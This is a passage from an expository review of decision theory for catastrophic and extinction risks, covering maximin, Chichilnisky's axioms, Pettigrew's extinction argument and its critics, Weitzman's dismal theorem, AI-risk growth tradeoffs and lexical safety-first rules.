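| Worst 1% | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Worst 0.8% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Worst one in a million | 1,000,000 | 8,000,000,000 |

The choice of cut-off therefore decides the ranking. Expected shortfall is a special case of Buchak's formula, in which r stays at 0 until p reaches the cut-off and then rises to 1 in a straight line. Its drawback is that it ignores all cases outside the chosen share. Over the worst one in a million cases, A's expected shortfall is 1 million deaths whether the probability of its disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. A regulator using that cut-off would therefore see no benefit in making the disaster a thousand times rarer.

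As the share shrinks towards zero, expected shortfall becomes *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin corresponds to setting r to 0 for every probability below 1 in Buchak's formula. It favours A over B, and would even if A's million deaths were certain and B's chance of extinction were one in a trillion.

In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi objected that nobody could live by maximin. He imagined someone with a dull job in New York who is offered a much better one in Chicago but would have to fly there. The worst outcome of accepting is death in a plane crash, so under maximin they must stay, however small the risk and however good the new job. By the same reasoning, they could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

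The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), responds by restricting maximin to a narrow set of cases that meet three conditions from John Rawls. First, the people deciding lack reliable probabilities or have good reason to discount the ones they have. Second, they care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin secures. Third, the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, because otherwise anyone could block a policy by imagining a disaster.

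These conditions exclude Harsanyi's traveller, who knows that crashes are rare and cares a great deal about the better job. They also exclude A and B, since both probabilities are given. Real extinction risks may meet the condition about probabilities, because nobody has a reliable figure for most of them. The condition about gains is harder to meet, since precautions against extinction often mean giving up something people want.

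### Chichilnisky's term for rare events

Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, looks for a rule that responds both to extreme outcomes, however rare, and to everything else. She argues that expected utility is *insensitive* to rare events. A rule is insensitive if, whenever it ranks option x above option y, there is some positive probability ε, which may depend on x and y, such that x still ranks higher however we change the outcomes in events less likely than ε.

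Expected utility is insensitive in this sense whenever utility has an upper and a lower limit. Let R be the difference between the limits, and let d be the amount by which x's expected utility exceeds y's. Changing the outcomes in an event of probability ε moves each expected utility by at most Rε, so x still ranks above y if ε is less than d/(2R). For A and B, d is 2,000 expected deaths and R is 8 billion deaths, so changing the outcomes in an event with a probability below 1 in 8 million cannot change their order.

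This objection is weaker than it sounds, because expected utility counts B's one-in-a-million chance of extinction in full, and the threshold gets smaller as two options get closer. Chichilnisky also points out that losing all irrigation water and farm produce in the United States would cut gross domestic product by at most 2.5%. That is a reason to distrust GDP as a measure of severity, but it has little to do with small probabilities.

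Her alternative has three axioms:

1. The score of an option is a linear and continuous function of its utilities.
2. The ranking is sensitive to rare events.
3. The ranking is sensitive to frequent events.

Expected utility fails the second axiom. Maximin fails the third, because changes to everything except the worst case make no difference to it. Chichilnisky proves that any rule satisfying all three has the form:

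score = λ × expected utility + (1 − λ) × φ

Here λ lies strictly between 0 and 1, and φ is an extra term that depends only on extreme events.

In *The topology of fear*, Chichilnisky (2009) shows that the second axiom is the exact negation of *monotone continuity*, an axiom that the economist Kenneth Arrow used. Under monotone continuity, anyone who prefers one cent to nothing must still prefer the cent when it comes with a small enough chance of death, which Arrow admitted may sound outrageous. Chichilnisky's axiom allows people to refuse any chance of death for a cent but accept a small one for a billion dollars or a cure for cancer.

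φ is hard to work out. In Chichilnisky's main example, it gives zero weight to every bounded range of states of the world but a weight of 1 to all the states together. Ordinary probabilities can't do this, because the probability of the whole must equal the sum of the probabilities of its separate parts, even when there are infinitely many parts. If the states are ever higher global temperatures, φ is the utility that an option approaches as the temperature rises without limit. For options whose utility approaches no limit, she needs the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees a suitable φ exists without giving a formula for it. Her axioms also don't determine the size of λ.

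Even knowing φ would not change the ranking of A and B. Chichilnisky shows that her theory is consistent with expected utility when every event under consideration has at least some minimum probability. Here that minimum is one in a million, so φ has no effect and A remains slightly worse.

Her practical example is an electricity company that maximises expected output while minimising the probability of a blackout. The company could do much the same by maximising expected utility with a fixed penalty for a blackout. Hammond (2015), in *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans*, sees the loss of ordinary additive probabilities as the drawback of her approach. He suggests that infinitely small probabilities might accommodate rare events without that loss.

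### Pettigrew's argument about hastening extinction

So far, being more cautious has meant worrying more about extinction, but survival is also risky, because some possible futures might be worse than extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, puts this point to *longtermists*, who think that securing a long and good future for humanity is among the most urgent priorities. He grants them that the value of a future is its total happiness minus its total suffering, and changes only the decision rule.

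His model has four futures. The unit of value is one year of an extremely happy life. The long futures contain 10 billion people at a time for a billion years. The last two columns show how much each future contributes to the value of humanity's prospects, first under expected value and then with r(p) = pᵏ and k = 1.5.

| Future | Probability | Value | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
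| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ | +100 trillion | +0.32 trillion |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | about 99% | 10¹¹ | +0.1 trillion | +0.1 trillion |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10⁴ | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ | −1 trillion | −1.5 trillion |
| Total | | | +99.1 trillion | −1.1 trillion |

Pettigrew then imagines a donor choosing between two charities. One makes extinction less likely by 1 in 100,000, and the other, which works for a painless end to humanity, makes it more likely by the same amount, with the probabilities of the other futures changing in proportion. Under expected value, donating to the first charity is worth about a billion happy life-years. With k = 1.5, the donor should give to the charity that makes extinction more likely. Pettigrew considers this value of k only moderately cautious. A birdwatcher with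 the same attitude would rather be sure of seeing 36 new species than have an even chance of seeing 100. Mogensen calculates that extinction becomes better than survival in this model once k exceeds about 1.38.

Most of the reversal comes from giving less weight to the best future. Its weight falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight of the miserable future rises by only half. A and B kept their order under the same kind of function because neither includes an unlikely gain.

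This argument applies only to people who are risk-averse themselves. To extend it to everyone, Pettigrew adapts Buchak's principle that we should choose for strangers as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. He imagines eight roped climbers whose leader must decide alone whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Five would prefer to go on and three would prefer to turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because anyone choosing for a group that might come to harm should give extra weight to its more cautious members. He doesn't give those members a veto, since a government may build nuclear power stations even if a few reasonable people find the risk too great. But most people are fairly risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a donor who is indifferent to risk may have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

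Pettigrew says he does not know what to conclude. In the abstract of the published version, he presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism and explicitly not as a case for hastening extinction.

### Replies to Pettigrew

The case for survival is stronger if art, science and other achievements make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. Pettigrew finds that to reverse his result, they would have to multiply the value of the happy future by more than about 2.5 if k = 1.5, and by about 8 if k = 1.6. His conclusion also holds for any initial probability of extinction. It is less secure if donors can make a good future more likely given survival, in which case small differences in k matter.

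Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, build on that last possibility. Someone who dreads a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism or war. For any reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to raise the chance of good futures than the chance of extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to comply, and the realistic alternatives, such as a great war or runaway climate change, could leave survivors in the miserable future that the donor wanted to prevent.

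This reply holds even if Pettigrew has the right decision theory. Mogensen also questions the model because it treats extinction as a safe outcome. Animals would remain, and another species or a misaligned artificial intelligence might replace humanity, with values much harder to predict than ours.

Uncertainty about the rest of the universe can also change which option is better. Mogensen illustrates this with a choice between 2 units of welfare for certain and an even chance of 1 or 4. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 1.75, so the certain 2 is better. Now suppose that the world already contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. When those units are included, the gamble is worth 5.57 and the certain gain 5.40, so the gamble is better.

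He then adds a similar background to Pettigrew's model: a 20% chance that the universe contains vast suffering, a 20% chance that it contains vast happiness, and otherwise nothing. The rule now favors survival for whole-number values of k up to 21. A happy human future in a universe full of suffering is no longer among the best possible outcomes, so the rule discounts it less steeply. The drawback is that a decision about humanity depends on guesses about distant life that we can't affect.

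The extension to donors who are not risk-averse faces a separate problem. Mogensen describes two people with the same cautious attitude and a lottery with 100 tickets. Under the first policy, Afryea gets $1 million for certain, and Beom-seok gets $5 million if one of ten tickets comes up. Under the second, Afryea has 89 tickets that pay $1 million, ten that pay $5 million and one that pays nothing, while Beom-seok has 11 that pay $1 million. The tickets can be arranged so that, whichever one comes up, the two policies pay the same pair of prizes, differing at most in who gets which. A rule based only on total welfare, such as Pettigrew's, therefore ranks the policies equally, even though both people prefer the first.

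Mogensen concludes that respect for people's attitudes requires us to work out each person's risk-weighted prospects before adding them up. We can't do this for people who may never exist, because they have no level of welfare in outcomes where they don't exist. Pettigrew answers that we have to justify only our risk function to other people, not the choice that results from it. Mogensen finds this implausible when everyone affected prefers the other option.

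Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give a different reason for the climbers' leader to turn back, which is that she should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also point out that our choices affect which attitudes to risk future people will have. Suppose a child born now would be cautious and face an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, while a different child born later would love risk and be sure of a merely satisfying life. The parent should wait according to the cautious child's attitude but not according to the risk-loving child's, so whichever child the parent has, the choice will be wrong by that child's attitude.

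### Independence and choices made in sequence

Risk-weighted expected utility violates independence, as A and B illustrate. With r(p) = p², A is worse than B. We can then add the coin toss used earlier to explain independence, with 100 million deaths on tails under either option.

- Option A with the coin toss: −75,004,975
- Option B with the coin toss: −75,007,950

B is now worse. The million deaths are no longer A's worst outcome, so they lose their extra weight, while extinction is still B's worst outcome and keeps its extra weight. A defender of independence will say that the disaster on tails is irrelevant. Buchak thinks a person may reasonably care about the gamble as a whole, including how its outcomes compare with one another.

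The disagreement has practical consequences when people choose in stages. Before the toss, this person wants A, but if the coin lands heads and they can choose again, they want B. Someone who foresees this change would accept 2,900 extra deaths for certain to fix A in advance, although they would have the same information about A and B when the time came. Buchak argues that a willingness to accept sure losses, or to forgo sure gains, does not show that such people are irrational, and answers critics in *Replies to Commentators* (2017). A person could also stick to the original plan, but they would then have to choose A when they think B is better.

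Kowalczyk and Venkatesh construct a similar case about extinction. There are two planets, and there is a 70% probability that all civilisations become utopias and a 30% probability that all become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and a dead planet 0. With r(p) = p², one civilisation is worth −2, which is worse than a dead planet. Humanity can end itself now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the other planet too.

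Ending humanity now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting seems clearly better for anyone who thinks that civilisation is a bad gamble. The possibility of two dead planets adds a middle outcome, which cuts the weight on utopia from 0.49 to about 0.12 but the weight on dystopia only from 0.51 to 0.28. Buchak has defended people who turn down free information on the ground that it might mislead them. That defence does not apply here, because waiting gives humanity a new ability and cannot mislead anyone.

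## How the utility of consumption changes the price of catastrophe

Economists who study climate change or dangerous technologies often measure harm by lost consumption, the goods and services people use, instead of by deaths. They then maximise ordinary expected utility, usually with this function:

u(c) = c¹⁻ᵍ ÷ (1 − g)

Here c is consumption and g measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2ᵍ. When g is 1, the formula divides by zero, so economists use the logarithm of c instead. They call the function *constant relative risk aversion* because someone who refuses a gamble over 10% of their income when poor will also refuse it when rich.

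If g is 2, then u(c) = −1/c. With today's consumption set at 1, this gives:

| Consumption | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.001 |
| 10 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −10 |
| 0.001 | −1,000 |

Utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and rises towards 0 without reaching it as consumption grows. Doubling consumption therefore provides half of all the utility that growth could ever add. Utility has a ceiling but no floor for every g above 1. Logarithmic utility has neither, and utility with g below 1 has a floor but no ceiling.

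If the utility of consumption has no lower bound, a small chance of collapse can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. An upper bound on that utility limits how much extinction risk economic growth can justify.

### The dismal theorem

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 1 in 10,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, and so on without end. With g = 2, each outcome adds the same amount to the expected disutility:

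- a tenth: 10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01
- a hundredth: 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01
- a thousandth: 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01

The list never ends, so the expected loss is infinite, even though every outcome is finite and the chance of any collapse is only about 1 in 900. If each step were 20 times rarer than the one before, instead of ten, the contributions would halve each time and add up to 0.02. The result depends on whether disasters become rarer faster than they become worse. A distribution has a *fat tail* when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly, which usually means more slowly than exponentially.

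Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that we should expect fat tails whenever a possible disaster lies far outside past experience. His model compares the present with a time roughly two centuries away. In its simplest version, the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If we know how wide the curve is, deep collapses are so improbable that the expected loss is finite. But we have to estimate the width from limited data, so we average over many possible curves, including a few very wide ones. The resulting distribution looks almost the same in the middle but has a much fatter tail.

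In such a distribution, each doubling of the fall in the logarithm of consumption reduces the probability by roughly the same factor. If that factor is 1,000 and g is 2, a fall to a ten-thousandth of today's consumption is about 1,000 times less likely than a fall to a hundredth, but 100 times as bad. The next doubling, to a hundred-millionth, is another 1,000 times less likely but 10,000 times worse. From then on, severity grows faster than probability shrinks. More observations raise the factor and delay the point where this begins, but no finite number of them prevents it.

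Strictly, Weitzman's *dismal theorem* is about the price people should pay today for one extra unit of consumption that is certain to arrive in the future. This price depends on the expected value of the extra unit. When g is 2, an extra unit is worth 1/c², which rises faster than the loss itself as c falls. Weitzman proves that the price grows without limit as the lowest possible level of consumption approaches zero. This result holds for any positive g, so the price can be infinite even where the expected loss is finite.

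In 2009 he guessed that doubling greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of causing more than 20°C. He described these figures as extremely crude and said they did not come from hard science. His argument does not need them to be right, because the difficulty of knowing such numbers makes the tail fat.

### A floor based on the value of life

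To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumes a level of consumption below which people die, and gives death a utility of 0. He derives this floor from the value of a statistical life, λ, expressed as a multiple of annual consumption per person. With g = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. Estimates for individuals put λ at around 100, which implies a floor of about 1%. Weitzman thinks λ is presumably much higher for civilisation as a whole, and a λ of 1,000 puts the floor at about 0.1%.

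With λ at 1,000, today's life is worth 1,000 units, so a 0.5% chance of catastrophe lowers expected utility by 5 units. Giving up 83% of consumption takes −1/c from −1 to −6, which is the same loss. Society should therefore be willing to give up as much as 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. If λ is 100, the same calculation gives 33%, and nobody knows λ for civilisation to within a factor of ten.

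The result for options A and B depends on where we apply λ. If we treat A's 1 million deaths as the loss of 1/8,000 of world consumption, and B's extinction as a fall in consumption to the floor, then B is 0.8λ times as bad as A. That is 80 times if λ is 100 and 800 times if it is 1,000. But this values A's victims only by what they would have consumed. If each of them also loses λ, the ratio returns to 0.8 and A is slightly worse again. So a curved utility function for consumption doesn't by itself make a death count for more when others die too.

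### Objections from Nordhaus and others

The economist William Nordhaus questioned how widely the theorem applies in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He developed the criticism in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), where he imagined that $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might end all consumption. If utility has no lower bound, we should spend the money even if the chance of impact is one in a number with a million zeros. He concluded that near-zero consumption should count as extremely but not infinitely bad.

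Weitzman agrees that nobody would pay an unlimited amount. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he replies that any floor turns the infinity into a large number whose size depends on obscure details of how we cut off the tail. He also points out that Nordhaus uses the same utility function, with g = 2, in his own climate model. If that function is unreliable in extreme cases, Nordhaus's recommendation to tighten emissions limits only gradually may be unreliable too.

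This reply succeeds as a warning about false precision but, as Weitzman admits, gives much less guidance on what to do. The theorem also applies beyond climate change. He argues that we know enough about asteroid orbits and past impacts to judge a large impact in the next two centuries about 10,000 times less likely than a climate cataclysm, but his comparison with other threats rests partly on what he calls raw intuition.

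Another objection is that an infinite price for the first unit of protection does not imply an infinite price for all of it. Horowitz and Lange, and separately Karp, made this point, as Millner (2013) explains in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*. Suppose future consumption has a 1% chance of being zero and will otherwise equal today's, and we can store food safely. With g = 2 and no discounting, the first crumb is infinitely valuable, but the best amount to store is only about 13% of today's consumption. If the chance of zero is one in a million, the best amount is 0.6%.

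Millner replies that no store is certain to survive a climate catastrophe. He considers a case in which spending changes the odds of warming but guarantees nothing. With the damage formula from Nordhaus's model and a standard fat-tailed distribution for warming, the expected loss is infinite if g is above 1.5. A steeper damage formula lowers this threshold to about 1.15. If no amount of spending makes the tail thinner, every policy has an infinite expected loss when g is above the threshold, and expected utility can't rank the policies.

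Physical limits may thin the tail. Nordhaus argues from Antarctic ice cores that a doubling of carbon dioxide is unlikely to warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Extreme warming would also take a very long time to arrive, so the temperature at any given date may have an upper limit. Millner thinks this could well be right. But a limit on temperature only limits the harm if some consumption survives at that temperature. Millner notes that the usual damage formulas assume some always does, even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood.

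Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history. In data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, output fell by more than 50% in 1.1% of country-years. If the chance of consumption falling below c is proportional to cᵏ, a lower k means a fatter tail. He estimated k at about 4.2 for all economic disasters and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He concluded that the theorem would require more risk aversion than economists normally observe, with a g of at least 4 if k is 3.

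That threshold appears to be too high by 1. Nordhaus derived it for the density of the distribution but estimated k from cumulative frequencies, and with k estimated that way, the price becomes infinite once g reaches k. On his estimate for the deepest falls, a g of 2.4 would make the price infinite, and the margin of error extends below 2. An infinite expected loss would still need a g of about 3.4. The countries in his data could also trade with their neighbours and receive aid, neither of which would be possible after a global collapse.

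Nordhaus also suggests waiting to learn how sensitive the climate is, then correcting course if necessary. Weitzman answers that about 35% of any carbon dioxide we emit is still in the air after a century and about 20% after a thousand years. It may therefore be too late to reverse a disaster by the time we recognise it.

The objection that Millner accepts is about the utility function itself. Nothing in the axioms of expected utility requires constant relative risk aversion, which economists use largely because it is convenient. He proposes adding a positive constant ν:

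u(c) = −(ν + c/g)¹⁻ᵍ

Both utility and the value of an extra unit of consumption are now finite at zero consumption. In an example with g = 4 and a very fat tail, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 cuts the price of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million, and raising it further changes the price little. Millner sees this as a reason to choose ν above 1. It also supports Weitzman, because choosing ν amounts to judging how bad a collapse would be, and that judgment alone accounts for the factor of 100 million.

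Millner points out that if people differ in how cautious they are, and caution has no upper limit, the sum of their utilities can be infinitely negative even though each person's utility has a floor. A vanishingly small minority could then determine what society should pay. Millner also notes that Weitzman's function depends on consumption per person, so if we take it literally, a disaster that killed half of humanity and left the survivors' incomes unchanged would count as no loss. Millner prefers to multiply the number of people by the amount by which their average utility exceeds a fixed positive level. This makes catastrophes count for less, because each lost life is worth only its utility above that level.

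### How much extinction risk faster growth can justify

The ceiling on utility matters when a technology could bring great wealth at some risk of extinction. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks under what conditions society should continue or stop rapid progress in artificial intelligence. Notes on an earlier lecture, published by Markus' Academy (2023), describe two models in which a planner decides whether to use AI.

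The utility function −1/c is always negative, so if death scored 0, everyone would be better off dead. Economists therefore add a constant, chosen to match the value people place on their lives. Suppose, in a simple model, that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today, that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and that each year of using AI carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society can switch AI off at any time and keep what it has gained.

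Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and puts 1% of the value of life at stake, so continuing is worthwhile only while a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to a year's consumption, and it rises much faster when g is high, because extra consumption is then worth little compared with staying alive.

| g | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Total extinction risk accepted |
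|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% |

With logarithmic utility, society should accept a one in three chance of extinction. With g = 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, it should stop before consumption has doubled. If the risk were 2% a year instead of 1%, society should never start, whatever g is.

With g = 2, today's life is worth 6 units, and infinite consumption would raise that only to 7. So a person should accept a risk of death of at most 1 in 7, or about 14%, to become infinitely rich tomorrow instead of staying at today's level. With logarithmic utility, enough wealth could justify any risk short of certain death.

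The same figures can be used to estimate how much people should pay to make AI safer, which Jones examined in a later paper. A 1% risk of extinction reduces each person's expected utility by 1% of 6, or 0.06 units, for every year they would have lived. With g = 2, giving up 5.7% of consumption reduces utility by the same amount. People should therefore be willing to give up that share every year for the rest of their lives to remove the risk. How much they should actually spend depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

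These calculations assume that AI only makes people richer. If it also helped them live longer, the ceiling on the utility of consumption would matter less, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra goods do.

In a 2026 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when it would be best for people now alive to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Nearly all of these people will otherwise die within a century. Suppose the average person has 40 years left and a successful superintelligence would extend that to 1,400. Developing it then gives people more expected years of life unless the chance that everyone dies immediately is above 97%. But if people discount future years at 3% a year, the threshold falls to about 30%, because discounting caps the value of a long life, much as a g above 1 caps the value of consumption.

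The main objection is that this counts only people who are alive now. Critics say a person can care less about future generations than about their own and still care whether humanity goes extinct, even if everyone alive is happy until the end. Bostrom replies that it is worth working out what follows from different moral views, and that his earlier work started from an impersonal one. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but the conclusion still depends on a view that many people reject.

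A little concern for the future may be enough to reverse the conclusion. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, and that delaying it by a year would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. In expectation, the delay saves 8 million of the people now alive but allows 60 million deaths, so it is a mistake if only people now alive count. If extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, the lower risk is equivalent to saving 80 million people, and delay is better.

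### When the expected value is undefined

In the dismal theorem, only the bad outcomes have a fat tail, so the expected loss is infinite. If good outcomes also have a fat enough tail, the expected value may be undefined. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that this may be true of humanity's future, even if every possible future has a finite value and we add up welfare without applying a curved utility function to it.

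He illustrates the problem with the *Pasadena game*. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the outcome is worth 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and −2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying each value by its probability gives the terms 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Added in that order, their sum approaches 0.69. If we take two positive terms for every negative one, it approaches 1.04, and other orders give any total we like. Since nothing in the game makes one order correct, the game has no expected value.

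Wilkinson grants that we might reasonably assign this game a probability of zero. His main argument instead uses a model of a future too distant for us to predict anything specific from our evidence. By then, life may have spread to places so far apart that the expansion of the universe prevents a disaster in one from reaching another. Each settlement, independently of the others, is at least as likely to found new ones as to die out. If the two are equally likely, a future with 100 times as many total settlement-years is only about ten times less likely. Since the average year might be good or bad, the distribution of value has fat tails in both directions. The good futures contribute plus infinity to the expected value and the bad ones contribute minus infinity, so the expected value is undefined.

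The model makes strong assumptions, which would fail if growth has a physical limit or if some exotic event could destroy life everywhere at once. Wilkinson replies that we don't know whether either is true, and that any positive probability of his model is enough, because mixing a gamble whose expected value is undefined with an ordinary one gives another gamble whose expected value is undefined. This holds even if good futures are more likely than bad ones. Expected value therefore cannot rank any two actions we might take. We cannot use it to conclude that saving a child is better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future are equally good.

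A utility function that flattens out at both ends would solve this, because very large totals would then add little to the sum. Wilkinson regards that as a new argument for departing from expected value, but he thinks we can extend the theory instead. An earlier proposal by Mark Colyvan compares two options percentile by percentile, from their worst outcomes to their best, and averages the differences. This gives the right answer about the cereals and the child, but it fails when an action changes the probability that humanity survives, because the differences then have no average.

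Wilkinson's own proposal, *Invariant Value Theory*, works as follows:

1. Arrange an option's outcomes from worst to best.
2. Cut off the same small share of probability at each end, and calculate the expected value of what remains.
3. Make the share smaller and smaller. If the result approaches a finite number, that number is the value of the option.

A gamble that is symmetric around zero gets a value of zero, because its two sides cancel however little we trim. Some options have no finite value even on this method, and Wilkinson compares them by applying the same trimming to Colyvan's percentile differences. The theory agrees with expected value wherever expected value exists.

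The theory implies that if good futures are more likely than bad ones in his model, any increase in the probability of survival, however small, is better than any finite benefit to people alive today. Option B is then worse than option A no matter how many people A would kill, provided that A leaves humanity's long-term prospects unchanged. If bad futures are more likely, it implies just as strongly that extinction is better. Someone who adopts the theory to avoid paralysis must therefore decide nearly every comparison between survival and present lives by guessing whether good or bad futures are more likely.

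The extended theory also violates the independence axiom. Wilkinson accepts this, citing proofs that any theory able to handle such gambles must give up independence or something equally plausible. Trimming both ends equally may also seem arbitrary, since trimming twice as much from the top as from the bottom would value a symmetric gamble below zero. He answers that only equal trimming always values a symmetric gamble at its midpoint. He does not claim that the theory can handle every model of the future that deserves some probability. If it can't, he thinks the case for a curved utility function becomes compelling again.

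## Giving catastrophe absolute priority

*Lexical expected utility* gives each option two scores and uses the second only to break ties on the first. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and look at the next one only if the first letters match. In the simplest version, which Stefánsson sets out, the rule works as follows:

1. Decide which outcomes count as catastrophes. The line between them and all other outcomes is the *harm threshold*.
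2. Give each outcome a catastrophe score, u₁, of −1 if it is a catastrophe and 0 if it is not.
3. Give each outcome an ordinary score, u₂, which is its utility in the usual sense.
4. Work out the expectation of each score separately. Call the results EU₁ and EU₂.
5. Choose the option with the higher EU₁. If the options tie, choose the one with the higher EU₂.

If an option has a probability q of catastrophe, then EU₁ = q × (−1) + (1 − q) × 0 = −q. The option with the highest EU₁ is therefore the one with the lowest probability of catastrophe. No benefit, however large, can make up for an increase in that probability.

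### The ranking of A and B

Suppose that extinction is the only catastrophe and that u₂ is minus the number of deaths.

| | EU₁ | EU₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0 | −10,000 |
| Option B | −0.000001 | −8,000 |

B is worse because its EU₁ is lower, regardless of expected deaths. If B's chance of extinction fell to one in a trillion, B would cause only 0.008 expected deaths, but it would still be worse because its EU₁ would still be below zero.

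Maximin gives the same ranking as the lexical rule, but the two rules differ when both options could end in extinction. If A also had a 1 in 2 million chance of extinction, maximin would rank the options equally, because their worst outcomes are the same. The lexical rule would still rank A higher, because its chance of extinction is half of B's.

This ranking assumes that A's disaster cannot lead to extinction. If the loss of a million people had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction later, through war or famine, A would be more likely than B to end humanity, and B would be better. If B's own chance of causing extinction were one in a trillion, a chance above 1 in 10 billion would be enough to reverse the ranking. The rule's verdict would then depend on a probability that nobody can estimate.

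Suppose that the death of a million people also counts as a catastrophe. A's EU₁ falls to −0.01, while B's stays at −0.000001, so A is now worse. It remains worse until B's chance of extinction reaches 1 in 100, when B's expected deaths would be 80 million. Both outcomes have a catastrophe score of −1, so the rule ignores that one kills 8,000 times as many people as the other. If we raise the threshold to 1,000,001 deaths, B becomes worse again. Stefánsson's main objection to the rule starts from this sensitivity to the threshold.

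### What follows from giving up continuity

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of expected utility theory if we drop the continuity axiom and keep the other three. Continuity makes some chance of extinction worth taking to save one life. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered lexical utilities, according to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025).

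*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states Hausner's theorem in modern terms. A person's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if we can give every outcome a list of scores such that the person always prefers the gamble whose expected scores rank higher in dictionary order. If one score is enough, the rule is ordinary expected utility. So anyone who rejects continuity but accepts the other axioms is committed to a lexical rule of some kind.

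Fishburn (1971), in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*, gave a simpler derivation, which also explains where the levels come from. He compares the gaps between worse and better gambles. Roughly, two gaps are on the same level if a small enough chance of the larger one matters no more than the smaller one, and each level needs its own score. The gap between one death and none is on the same level as the gap between a million deaths and none if some chance of losing a million people is worth taking to save one person. If no chance of extinction is worth taking to save one person, the gap between extinction and survival belongs to a higher level.

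Hausner's theorem does not determine how many levels there are or which outcomes belong to the highest. Shakerinava and colleagues, who are interested in AI systems that must put safety before everything else, add a condition that produces exactly two levels. Under this condition, which they call *Safety First*, any gamble with some chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than any gamble with none. They keep continuity for gambles between safe outcomes and prove that the scores must then be equivalent to (−1, 0) for the unsafe outcome and (0, u) for a safe one, which is the rule described above.

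Safety First only covers choices between some risk and none, but independence extends it to every other choice. Suppose option P carries a 1% risk of extinction and option Q carries a 2% risk. Independence requires us to set aside the 1% chance of extinction they share. In the remaining 99% of cases, P is safe, while Q has a 1 in 99 chance of extinction. P is therefore better according to Safety First, whatever Q's other benefits.

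Independence rules out the position, which may sound more moderate, of refusing any risk of extinction where there was none before but being willing to bargain over whether an existing risk should be 1% or 2%. Since humanity already faces some risk of extinction, anyone who accepts both conditions must give absolute priority to removing even a billionth of it.

An advantage of the rule is that nobody needs to estimate how bad extinction is. Two options tie on EU₁ only if they have the same probability of extinction. Any ordinary score we give extinction, whether 8 billion deaths or 8 quadrillion, therefore lowers both options' expected scores by the same amount and doesn't affect which one ranks higher.

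Shakerinava and colleagues compare the rule with two more familiar ways to put safety first, a cap on the risk and a penalty for it. Applied to A and B, they work like this:

- *Cap.* Exclude any option whose chance of extinction is above a limit, then minimise expected deaths. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, both options pass and B is better. With a limit of 1 in 10 million, only A passes.
- *Penalty.* Add a fixed number of deaths to the toll whenever extinction occurs. B is worse if the penalty is above 2 billion.
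- *Lexical priority.* B is worse, and there is no limit or penalty to choose.

A cap also has the drawback that it violates independence as well as continuity, and it can reward people for acting at random. Suppose a factory must keep its risk of catastrophe at or below 1%. It can use a productive machine with a 2% risk or a less productive one with no risk. Its best policy is to toss a coin to choose between them, which brings the overall risk to exactly 1%. Under the lexical rule, the factory uses the safe machine, and tossing a coin could never improve on that.

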